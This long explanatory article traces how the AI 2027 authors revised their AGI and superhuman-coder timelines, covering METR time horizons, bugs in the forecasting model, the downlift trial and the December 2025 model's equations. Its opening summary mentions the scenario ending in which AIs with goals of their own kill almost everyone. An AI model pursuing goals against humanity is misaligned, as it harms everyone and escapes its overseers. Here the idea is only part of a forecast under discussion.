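# How the authors of AI 2027 and other 2027 AGI scenarios revised their timelines

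## What the authors forecast in April 2025, and the terms they used

AI 2027 is a narrative forecast of how artificial intelligence could surpass people at every kind of mental work within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research organisation, published it in April 2025. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the organisation after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, a former director of the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, who handled the forecasts of computing power and security; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more readable. In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In March 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, obtains an AI that can do all of its coding. That AI speeds up research on its successors, and by December 2027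 the company has a superintelligence. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and its AIs turn out to serve human goals.

The scenario reached far more people than forecasts of this kind usually do. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, according to Kokotajlo's interviewer at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Part of the interest came from Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he had published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of AI's near future. Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it had held up remarkably well, while listing its misses, such as a predicted wave of AI propaganda that never came. The detailed story format also helped. Lifland said in an August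 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that few people had played a scenario through to the end in detail, and that readers find a story more pressing than an abstract argument. The story also gave precise dates, backed by research supplements, and the authors have revised those dates in public ever since.

### The milestones

People use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean many different things, so the authors forecast a series of narrower milestones. The lowest in April 2025 was the Superhuman Coder (SC). Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement on when SC would arrive, defined it by how many agents an AI company could run and how fast they would code. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the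 company's best engineer. The definition covers the coding involved in AI research but not the choice of which experiments to run.

In later work, the authors replaced the SC with a similar but somewhat less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the milestone as the full automation of coding.

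The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can also do the part of an AI researcher's job that the SC definition leaves out. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement on what happens after the SC, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) required the SAR to match the best human AI researcher while being 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The authors later used the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

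Both of these milestones concern AI research. For general ability, the authors now use Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what "AGI" means in their charts. Superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Takeoff Forecast* defined "much better" as a lead over the best professional in a field that is twice that professional's lead over the median one. The authors call the period from automated coding or research to superintelligence "takeoff".

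### METR's time horizon

The authors estimated when AI would take over coding by extending a trend from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on them or estimates how long they would need. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the AI's success rate, which is near 100% for tasks that take a person seconds and falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the AI's 50% time horizon. The stricter 80% horizon is about five times shorter. In March 2025, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, was 15 minutes.

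METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, and about every 3.5 months from 2024 onward, though the faster rate is based on few data points. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* responds to the criticism of relying too heavily on straight lines by saying that a straight line is a great place for a forecast to start. It is harder to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder (SC) needs. Nobody has measured this, and Lifland told AXRP that people "disagree wildly" about it.

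### Why one forecast gives three dates

Each author's forecast is a probability distribution over possible dates, and the authors have summarized theirs in at least three ways. The modal year is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone has been reached. The third summary is the date a model gives when it is run once with every input set to its median.

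These differ because delays can be larger than lucky breaks. A step expected to take two years can finish at most two years early, but it can run over by ten. In an invented example, AI must clear two obstacles in succession, starting in 2025, and each independently takes 1, 2, 4 or 8 years with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The total is then 2 years with 16% probability, 3 years with 24%, 4 with 9%, 5 with 16%, 6 with 12%, and 8 or more with 23%. The most likely total is 3 years, so the modal year is 2028. The median for each obstacle is 2 years, so a run with median inputs gives 4 years, or 2029. The chance of finishing within 4 years is only 49%, so the median of the whole forecast is 5 years, or 2030. All three dates describe the same beliefs, so a newspaper that compared the first with the third would report a two-year delay even though nobody had changed their mind.

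In both versions of the authors' model, Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder (SC) was later than his modal year. In one version, the median was August 2027 and the modal year was 2026. In the other, the median was December 2028 and the modal year was 2027.

### The two models of April 2025

Those two versions took different routes to the SC. Both assumed no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption of supply chains.

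In the simpler one, time-horizon extension, Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic counted the doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon and the horizon an SC would need. Lifland put the requirement at ten years of human work on METR's scale, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. Ten work-years are 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes, so Lifland's central figure implies a little over 16 doublings. The pair assumed 4.5 months per doubling, a compromise between METR's long-run and recent rates. At that rate, the doublings would take 73 months and end in spring 2031.

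Lifland gave a 45% chance, however, to a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The sum then becomes

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 37 months,

which ends in spring 2028. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only 45 months on this assumption. His reason for taking it seriously, as he explained it to AXRP, is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon at all, so the curve has to bend upwards at some point. He also thinks that the step from a 100-year task to a 500-year task calls for fewer new skills than the step from one minute to five. When the bend comes is a matter of judgement, and he named the shape of the curve as one of the method's two big limitations. The simulation also allowed for AI speeding up AI research before the SC arrives, for the time needed to make the system fast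 and cheap enough, and for companies' internal models being ahead of their public ones. With all of this in, his median was August 2027.

The second model, benchmarks and gaps, begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which human experts had up to 8 hours. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to the best AI scores and projected that AIs would match roughly the best human performance some time in 2026. Such an AI still could not do an engineer's job, so they listed what would be missing and estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, each gap would take to close. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made their own estimates.

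| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland's median (months) | FutureSearch's median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or other ready-made feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |

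Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months and FutureSearch's to 74.6. Their estimates differ most over feedback. Lifland's intuition was that an AI able to finish long projects would generalise to vaguer ones without much trouble, though he admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him while real-world impact lagged. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents had earned their RE-Bench scores by consulting the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and that much real work has no such function.

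The simulation then shortened this period because AI would be speeding up research along the way. Lifland estimated that an SC would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster, with the speed-up building towards that level as the gaps closed. Much of the difference between 42.5 months at the 2024 pace and a median of December 2028 therefore depends on how much AI helps before it can code unaided. There was little direct evidence about this in early 2025.

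Each forecaster finally gave an all-things-considered forecast, a personal view that adjusts the model's output for whatever the model leaves out.

| Median date for the SC (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
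| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Each personal forecast was later than the forecasts from the models behind it. Lifland moved his forecast for the superhuman coder (SC) to 2030 because the model might be mistaken or incomplete, and because other approaches suggested later dates. He then added a year to get from SC to AGI, which put his AGI median at 2031. Kokotajlo's AGI median was 2028, and he gave roughly 40% to AGI by the end of 2027.

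To forecast the steps after the superhuman coder (SC), Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the SC would arrive in March 2027, as it does in the scenario. On that assumption, their median dates were July 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and April 2028 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The ASI median was four months later than the scenario's date, and the 80% interval ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

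### How the authors had reached these dates

Both men had given median forecasts before 2025. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project reconstructed both series from old public statements and survey answers in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo had followed AI since about 2013. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which Lifland converts to a median of around 2070. By early 2020 he had raised the 30% to 40%, or a median near 2050. In November 2020 he gave about even odds that "the point of no return" would come by 2030, and in August 2021 his AGI median was 2029. His median had moved about forty years earlier in three years, by far the largest shift in either man's forecasts, and the organisation's account doesn't explain any of these changes. Part of the apparent jump may come from the wording, since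 a point of no return could precede AGI by years.

Kokotajlo's median fell to 2027 in December 2022 and stayed there for two years. The account links the change to his joining OpenAI, but it dates that event to both early and late 2022, and in the statement it quotes, he says only that his timelines had "shortened somewhat". Lifland told AXRP that in early 2024, when work on the scenario began, Kokotajlo thought AI systems already seemed good at almost everything except long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps while noticing and correcting mistakes. Companies had barely begun to train for that, so he thought a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark that would remain unsolved after 2027 if its trend continued.

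The benchmarks-and-gaps argument bears on that last point because it starts from the premise that AI systems will master the benchmarks and focuses on the work that would remain. In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 and named the argument as his main reason. He added that he was probably receptive to it because events such as "the pretraining slowdown", meaning weaker gains from enlarging the first and most general stage of a model's training, had already shaped his intuitions.

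Lifland started with a late date and moved it earlier. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was about 2060, close to that of Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. He was applying a rule of thumb that people who work on AI and AI safety lean towards early dates. In July 2022 he moved to 2050, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By January 2024 he was at 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was probably because progress, including GPT-4, had been faster than he expected. He moved to 2035 in mid-2024, which he attributes at least partly to spending time around people with earlier dates, an influence his rule of thumb had been meant to discount. In December 2024 he moved to 2032, because early versions of his own model gave earlier dates than he had expected and AI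 scores on RE-Bench were higher than he would have guessed. He moved to 2031 based on the finished model.

The same modelling led Kokotajlo to move his median later and Lifland to move his earlier. Between mid-2024 and April 2025, the gap between their medians shrank from eight years to three. This is some evidence that both were responding to the argument, though they also worked together on the same project every day.

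### Why the scenario kept 2027

By publication, no one on the team had 2027 as their median. Alexander explained in his announcement that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and that "it would be annoying to change". Lifland later told AXRP that the story's timing had followed Kokotajlo's median when drafting began, and that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. He added that basically everyone on the team regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

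The order of work affects how much the supplements support the date. Lifland said the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late in the project. They influenced the spacing of the milestones in the story, but otherwise served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning. The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's judgement in early 2024, and it was plausible under the 2025 models.

Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers think of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast. Kokotajlo thought that pace a good deal more likely, at roughly 40% by the end of 2027, while Lifland's central expectation was much slower than the story. These qualifications were public from the first day, but the title gave only the year, and people later disputed whether it had misled readers.

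## Why the dates moved later between May and November 2025

Between April and November 2025, Lifland's median date for AGI moved four years later and Kokotajlo's moved about two. In January 2026, AI Futures Project published Lifland's record of both men's forecasts, which lists four changes in this period.

| Month in 2025 | Forecaster | Median date for AGI | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the April model, and "downlift" |
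| August | Kokotajlo | 2028 to the end of 2029 | Better timelines models, and slightly slower progress than expected |
| November | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 to "around 2030" | Events running somewhat slower than the scenario |
| November | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from the model the authors published in December |

Lifland probably made the July change in stages. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) quotes his 28 June estimate, which gave a median of roughly 2032 and a 15 to 20% chance of AGI by 2027. Kokotajlo's November change is small and may only be rounding. Lifland treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, which makes Kokotajlo's change half a year.

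A forecast can move later for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a corrected mistake in the forecasting model. It can also move later because AI progressed more slowly than the forecaster expected, or because the forecaster deferred to someone with later dates. Deferring makes the forecast more accurate only if that person knew something the forecaster didn't.

### Errors in the April model

AI Futures Project had offered to pay people who found faults in its timelines model. It paid $500 each to Peter Johnson and titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who published a long critique in June 2025. In December, it published *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which rejected most of titotal's objections but admitted several mistakes.

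The most consequential mistake that titotal found concerned AI's help with AI research. The model assumed that AI already made algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast in spring 2025, and that a superhuman coder (SC) would make it 8.5 times as fast. The program had to fill in the values between. Lifland meant it to work with the gain alone, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, because he thought that doubling any percentage speed-up is about equally hard. The code worked with the whole multiplier instead. If *f* is the fraction of the way to the SC, the two rules are:

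- intended: 1 + 0.1 × 75^*f*
- as coded: 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^*f*

The intended and coded rules agree at both ends, but halfway along, the intended rule gives a speed-up of 1.87 and the coded rule gives 3.06. The published model therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would help before it could code unaided. titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards. For dates in the past, the coded rule gives multipliers below 1, which would mean that researchers once worked more slowly with AI than without it. The authors wrote that they would have caught the bug if they had run this check before publication.

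Fixing this bug alone moved the median date for the SC nine months later in the time-horizon version of the model. With all the corrections, Lifland's median in that version moved from August 2027 to November 2029, or from 28 to 55 months after publication, and the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Most of the additional shift came from other changes that Johnson and titotal had prompted, and a small part came from the authors' own improvements.

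The authors called corrections of this size normal in a young field. They cited Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model of AI progress, in which fixing some key estimates moved the median for transformative AI about ten years earlier. That is a reasonable defence of publishing rough models, but it also means nobody should rely heavily on any one model's median.

Lifland's own April median of 2030 for the superhuman coder (SC) already allowed for the model being wrong, and the corrected model gave almost the same date. If that allowance was for mistakes of this kind, finding them should have moved his forecast less than it moved the model's. He still moved his AGI median by two years, partly for other reasons. He had apparently kept an allowance for errors and omissions remaining in the corrected model.

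The authors stood by the superexponential trend, to which Lifland had given a 45% chance, after titotal pointed out that it reaches infinity on a date that doesn't depend on where it starts. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would get there in 45 months, the same time as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. That answers the nanosecond example, but the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last is still a judgement. By December the authors thought that 45% had been too low, which on its own would have moved their dates earlier.

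They also raised their central estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. Over the roughly 16 doublings that Lifland's SC requires, the longer doubling time adds 16 to 24 months if the trend is a plain exponential. They wrote that results from new AI models were not the main reason for this change either.

### The "downlift" result

Downlift, the opposite of uplift, means that people work more slowly with AI than without it. METR found downlift in a randomized trial of software developers, reported in July 2025 in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues).

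METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real work for their project, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

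Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before the trial, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics had expected a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning had expected 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. Many of the five were specific to the setting, and the researchers warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would fail in the same setting. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers also knew their code unusually well, so an assistant could help them less than it could help a newcomer.

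Lifland didn't explain how the result entered his forecast, but it is relevant to the weakest number in the April model, the starting speed-up of 1.1. That number was a guess with no measurements behind it, and the trial showed that people can misjudge such effects by almost 40 percentage points. The guess matters because the model calculates later speed-ups from it. If AI had sped up research by only 1% in spring 2025 instead of 10%, the intended rule would give a speed-up of 1.27 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. These figures are only an illustration, since the time an open-source developer needs to fix a bug is a poor measure of how fast an AI company makes algorithmic progress.

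Jurkovic, Lifland's co-author on the April timelines forecast, also moved his dates later that month. His estimate of when AI would be able to do more than 95% of the remote jobs of 2022 went from about three years away to about four. FutureSearch quotes him as saying that a single result was a big part of the reason. He doesn't name the result in the quotation, but the timing fits METR's trial.

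METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

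METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were dropping out of the experiment. More developers than before refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI. Others had trouble recording their hours because they did unrelated work while an AI agent was running.

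The first trial partly had the same problem. One of the developers who took part wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back important or daunting tasks, and large open-ended ones on which AI might have helped more. He thought the result could be valid for its moment but that people would be wrong to cite it three months later. METR now considers it likely that AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The slowdown was therefore a fair reason to doubt the April estimate of how much AI helped in spring 2025, but a poor guide to how much it would help by 2026. METR's follow-up came too late to affect any of the 2025 revisions.

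### Greenblatt's argument and Kokotajlo's August revision

After OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviewed his forecasts in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year, he had given the full automation of AI research and development a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He lowered these to 15% and 45%.

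At the start of the year, he had thought AI might improve very fast in 2025. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from success and failure on tasks, and he could imagine 50% time horizons reaching 8 hours by the summer. Progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than usual. By his count, time horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Even that acceleration might have been a single jump when OpenAI released o3, with ordinary progress since. In a reply to a reader on Redwood Research's blog (2025), he said that most of his update did not come from GPT-5, although its release had prompted him to write.

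He expected horizons to double about every 170 days. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes, and a month of work is about 167 hours, so AI needed between eight and nine more doublings to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. At his rate, that would take four years, until about August 2029. He expected it to take around two more years for AI to do all of the engineering in AI research, since benchmark tasks are easier than real work. He allowed roughly another three months to a year and a half for the rest of the research. This gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033, which fits his 45% probability by the start of 2033. To have month-long tasks by the start of 2028, horizons would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance.

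The same evidence can also be used to argue for earlier dates. A trend that holds for another year deserves more trust, and Greenblatt agreed that 2025 had made it less likely that progress was about to level off. But he thought it mattered more that the very fast progress he had considered plausible had not happened.

Kokotajlo discussed the argument with Greenblatt in August, then recommended it and said he agreed with its direction. But his median for AGI was the end of 2029, more than three years before Greenblatt's median for full automation of AI research, even though such automation is, if anything, an easier milestone than AGI as Kokotajlo defines it.

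Greenblatt traced his disagreement with Kokotajlo to two judgements. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that a superexponential trend would make doublings in task length twice as fast on average before AI reached month-long tasks, while Greenblatt gave 10 or 15%. That speed would bring AI to month-long tasks in about August 2027 instead of August 2029. Greenblatt also expected a longer gap between succeeding at month-long benchmark tasks and automating research engineering. Neither judgement had much to do with the events of 2025. Greenblatt thought a plain exponential still fitted the past data well, and Kokotajlo's organisation relied mainly on conceptual arguments for expecting faster-than-exponential growth.

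### GPT-5 against the scenario's curve

By November, Kokotajlo was saying that events seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario, and news coverage of the later dates soon followed. Comparing new AI systems' time horizons with the curve on the AI 2027 website is a poor test of this, because the curve didn't come from the timelines model. Lifland had drawn a simplified trend, in which each doubling of the time horizon was supposed to be 15% quicker than the last, and had run out of time to replace it with a real model run. A bug also made the curve climb too steeply in 2025, although it ended up in a similar place by early 2027. A new AI system could therefore fall below the published curve and still be in line with the timelines model.

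In April the same flaw had the opposite effect. Kokotajlo and Alexander said OpenAI's new models fell on or near the published curve, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell. Compared with the actual forecasting model, those results would have looked ahead of schedule.

A fairer comparison runs the April model forward from its starting horizon of 15 minutes on 1 April. If horizons double every 4.5 months, they reach about 29 minutes by GPT-5's release date. If they double every 7 months, as in METR's long-run trend, they reach about 23 minutes. GPT-5's horizon of 26 minutes is halfway between the two. The superexponential version of the model gives almost the same figure as the plain one here, because its 10% cut in doubling time per doubling has not had time to add up.

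The doubling time the authors calculated from GPT-5 depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, they got about 7 months, which matches the slow trend. Counting from their model's publication on 1 April, they got about 4 months, which matches the fast one. The second figure is wrong because they counted 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August instead of 4.2. The corrected doubling time is 5.3 months, which supports neither trend over the other.

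A single model measured over a few months can't establish how fast horizons are growing or whether that rate will eventually change, but it does show how much growth the scenario still required. In AI 2027, by March 2027 AI can do tasks that take skilled people years. Getting from 26 minutes to even one working year takes about 12 doublings, and only 19 months remained, so each doubling would have to take 1.6 months on average. No trend measured so far had been that fast. AI 2027 predicted that the trend would speed up and that AI would help with its own development, so slow early doublings didn't rule the scenario out, but they meant that more of the acceleration had to happen later, in less time.

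### How far the authors relied on each other

Correcting errors contributed more to Lifland's July revision than to any of the other three, and the downlift result contributed new evidence. His November revision came from building a different model. In a 22 August post that FutureSearch quotes, Kokotajlo attributed his August revision to both "improved timelines models" and "slightly slower than expected progress in general", but didn't say how much each contributed.

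Neither man said he changed his date out of deference to someone else. The most likely case of deference is Kokotajlo's August conversation with Greenblatt, but if Kokotajlo had simply been deferring, he would have moved much closer to Greenblatt's date. He agreed with Greenblatt that the evidence pointed to a later date but kept his own view of the curve of AI progress.

He relied on Lifland's modelling. In February he had named the benchmarks-and-gaps argument as his main reason for moving to 2028, and in August he again cited better models. An error in the shared model, or its correction, could affect both men's forecasts. Both moved their forecasts to later dates in the summer of 2025, but this is weaker evidence of slower AI progress than if two independent forecasters had done so.

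FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected superhuman coders (SCs) much later than Lifland and Jurkovic did, took the revisions as light evidence that it had been right about the direction. It also pointed to company priorities, which none of the authors had given as a reason. The scenario requires at least one leading company to devote most of its resources to AI for its own research. By October, FutureSearch thought that only Anthropic was focusing heavily on speeding up its research this way, while OpenAI had moved towards consumer products such as its Sora video app. FutureSearch conceded that if the takeoff came in 2029 or 2032, the other forecasters would still have been closer than it was.

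## The revised model of December 2025 and why it gave later dates

The authors published the AI Futures Model on 31 December 2025. Its early results had led Lifland to move his AGI median to 2035 the month before. In April the authors had used one model for progress up to the superhuman coder (SC) and another for progress after it. The new model simulates the whole path at once, and its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). AI Futures Project said that its forecast for full coding automation was now roughly three to five years later than the April model's, and that better modelling had changed the authors' views more than new evidence about AI had.

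### How compute and research produce better AI

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A company can double its effective compute by training on twice as many chips, or by finding a method that needs half as many for the same result. The authors supply a projection of how much compute the leading company will have each year. The model has to calculate software efficiency itself, because AI can help improve it.

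In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a METR researcher condensed the model into a few equations. The equations form a loop that begins with coding. Coding consists of many tasks, and the share that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so those that AI can't do limit the overall pace of coding. If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks at negligible cost and all the human coders move to the rest, the company's coding labour is multiplied by (1 − *f*)^(−1.5), which is 2.8 when AI does half the tasks and 32 when it does nine-tenths. The model takes roughly the square root of this figure, because ten programmers working in parallel can't finish a project ten times as fast as one. Coding speeds up 1.7 times in the first case and 5.6 times in the second.

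Researchers also need chips for their experiments. Let *L* be the coding speed-up and *C* the compute available for experiments compared with today, after an allowance for diminishing returns. The pace of experiments is

*X* = (α*C*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Because ρ is negative, even unlimited coding labour can raise the pace of experiments only up to a ceiling set by the supply of chips. The authors' 90% interval for this ceiling runs from 2 to 201 times the starting pace. AI could write most of a company's code without speeding up its research very much. If the ceiling were 20, for example, automating half of coding would make experiments go about 1.2 times as fast, and automating nine-tenths about 1.8 times as fast.

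The model multiplies the pace of experiments by research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The median researcher has a taste of 1, while a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7 and so gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. As effective compute grows, AI moves up this scale and replaces the people it outperforms. The company's taste is the average after these replacements. It rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on AI's choices.

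Taste multiplied by the pace of experiments gives research effort, which improves software according to an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

growth rate of *S* = research effort / *S*^β

*S* is software efficiency, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's central value for β, about 0.315, a company needs about twice the research effort to keep improving its software at the same rate once that software is ten times as efficient. Better software raises effective compute, which increases AI's share of coding and improves its taste, and the loop repeats.

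### The three stages

The same equations apply throughout, but the authors divide the path into three stages because different parts of the loop matter most at different times. The first stage ends with the AC, which they define for the simulation as an AI that could use 5% of a present-day AI company's compute to do as much coding as the company's human staff would do without AI.

In the second stage, AI catches up in research taste. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which no longer has to meet the April requirements for speed and number of copies. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste already is when the AC arrives and how quickly it improves. It also depends on how much automated coding can help while chips for experiments are scarce.

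The third stage begins when AI can do all the research on its successors. In some simulations, AI advances from the SAR to superintelligence (ASI) within months. In others, the feedback dies out, and the company needs more compute to reach ASI.

The loop covers only AI research, so the model has to convert research ability into general ability, and the authors call this conversion very rough. They count an AI as TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. An error in the conversion would change the TED-AI dates but not the AC dates.

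### How the time horizon sets the date

AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an AC needs. Earlier forecasters estimated compute requirements by comparison with the human brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", for example, gave a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. AI Futures Project thinks AI's measured performance is now better evidence.

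One author described the procedure on LessWrong. The team first calculates how effective compute would have grown if humans alone had done the research. They use this to replace the dates on METR's chart with amounts of effective compute. They then extend the resulting curve to the horizon they think an AC needs and read off the effective compute required. Finally, they fit the S-shaped curve for coding tasks so that it reaches 100% at that amount and matches their estimate of how much AI helps coders today.

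A simpler calculation in calendar time shows which assumptions matter. Suppose the 80% horizon is 27 minutes at the end of 2025 and an AC needs a horizon of three working years, or about 6,000 hours. The horizon must then grow about 13,300-fold, or 13.7 doublings. At Lifland's central estimate of the current doubling time, 5.5 months, it would reach three working years after 75 months, in spring 2032. His central estimate of the required horizon is much higher, at 125 working years. The last column below shows the result if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the superexponential version of the April model.

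| Horizon an AC needs | Doublings | Date if every doubling takes 5.5 months | Date if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 13.7 | Spring 2032 | Mid-2029 |
| 125 working years | 19.1 | Autumn 2034 | End of 2029 |

Raising the required horizon from 3 to 125 years delays the date by about two and a half years if the doubling time stays constant, but by only about six months if doublings get shorter, because the last ones are so quick. This requirement therefore matters most to people who reject superexponential growth. Kokotajlo set his lower than Lifland's. On LessWrong he agreed with the METR researcher that 125 years was "complete overkill" for reaching the point where coding is no longer the bottleneck. The researcher thought even three years was more than enough.

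The full model ties the horizon to effective compute rather than to the calendar. The horizon takes longer to double if companies run into limits on chips, investment, energy or recruitment, and less time if AI speeds up research. One reader on LessWrong objected to the adjustment for these limits. The reader argued that Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, had followed a straight line over time more closely than it followed investment, and expected AI to behave similarly until shortly before the AC. Another reader cited Nagy and colleagues (2013), who examined 62 technologies and found that cumulative production predicted falling costs slightly better than time did, though the two were hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially. Adjusting for slower investment is reasonable if investment does slow, but the historical record doesn't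 show clearly how large the adjustment should be.

Kokotajlo changed only the growth curve in his own settings, from superexponential to plain exponential, and the AC moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used a doubling time of about four months, close to the recent trend, it moved back to 2030. The date is even more sensitive under Lifland's settings. When one of the authors changed them so that each doubling was only 1% easier than the last, the AC moved to January 2040. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), plausible changes to this parameter could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. Its author, who had also summarised the equations, said he would not endorse such sensitivity.

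### The dispute over superexponential growth

The case for superexponential growth still rested on Lifland's argument that AI will eventually have no finite time horizon. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a self-described physicist replied that any finite machine has a finite horizon. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software engineering does ten years of it, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman, and its horizon could keep doubling at the usual rate after that. Chess programs overtook the best human players long ago and have kept improving, but their ratings are still finite.

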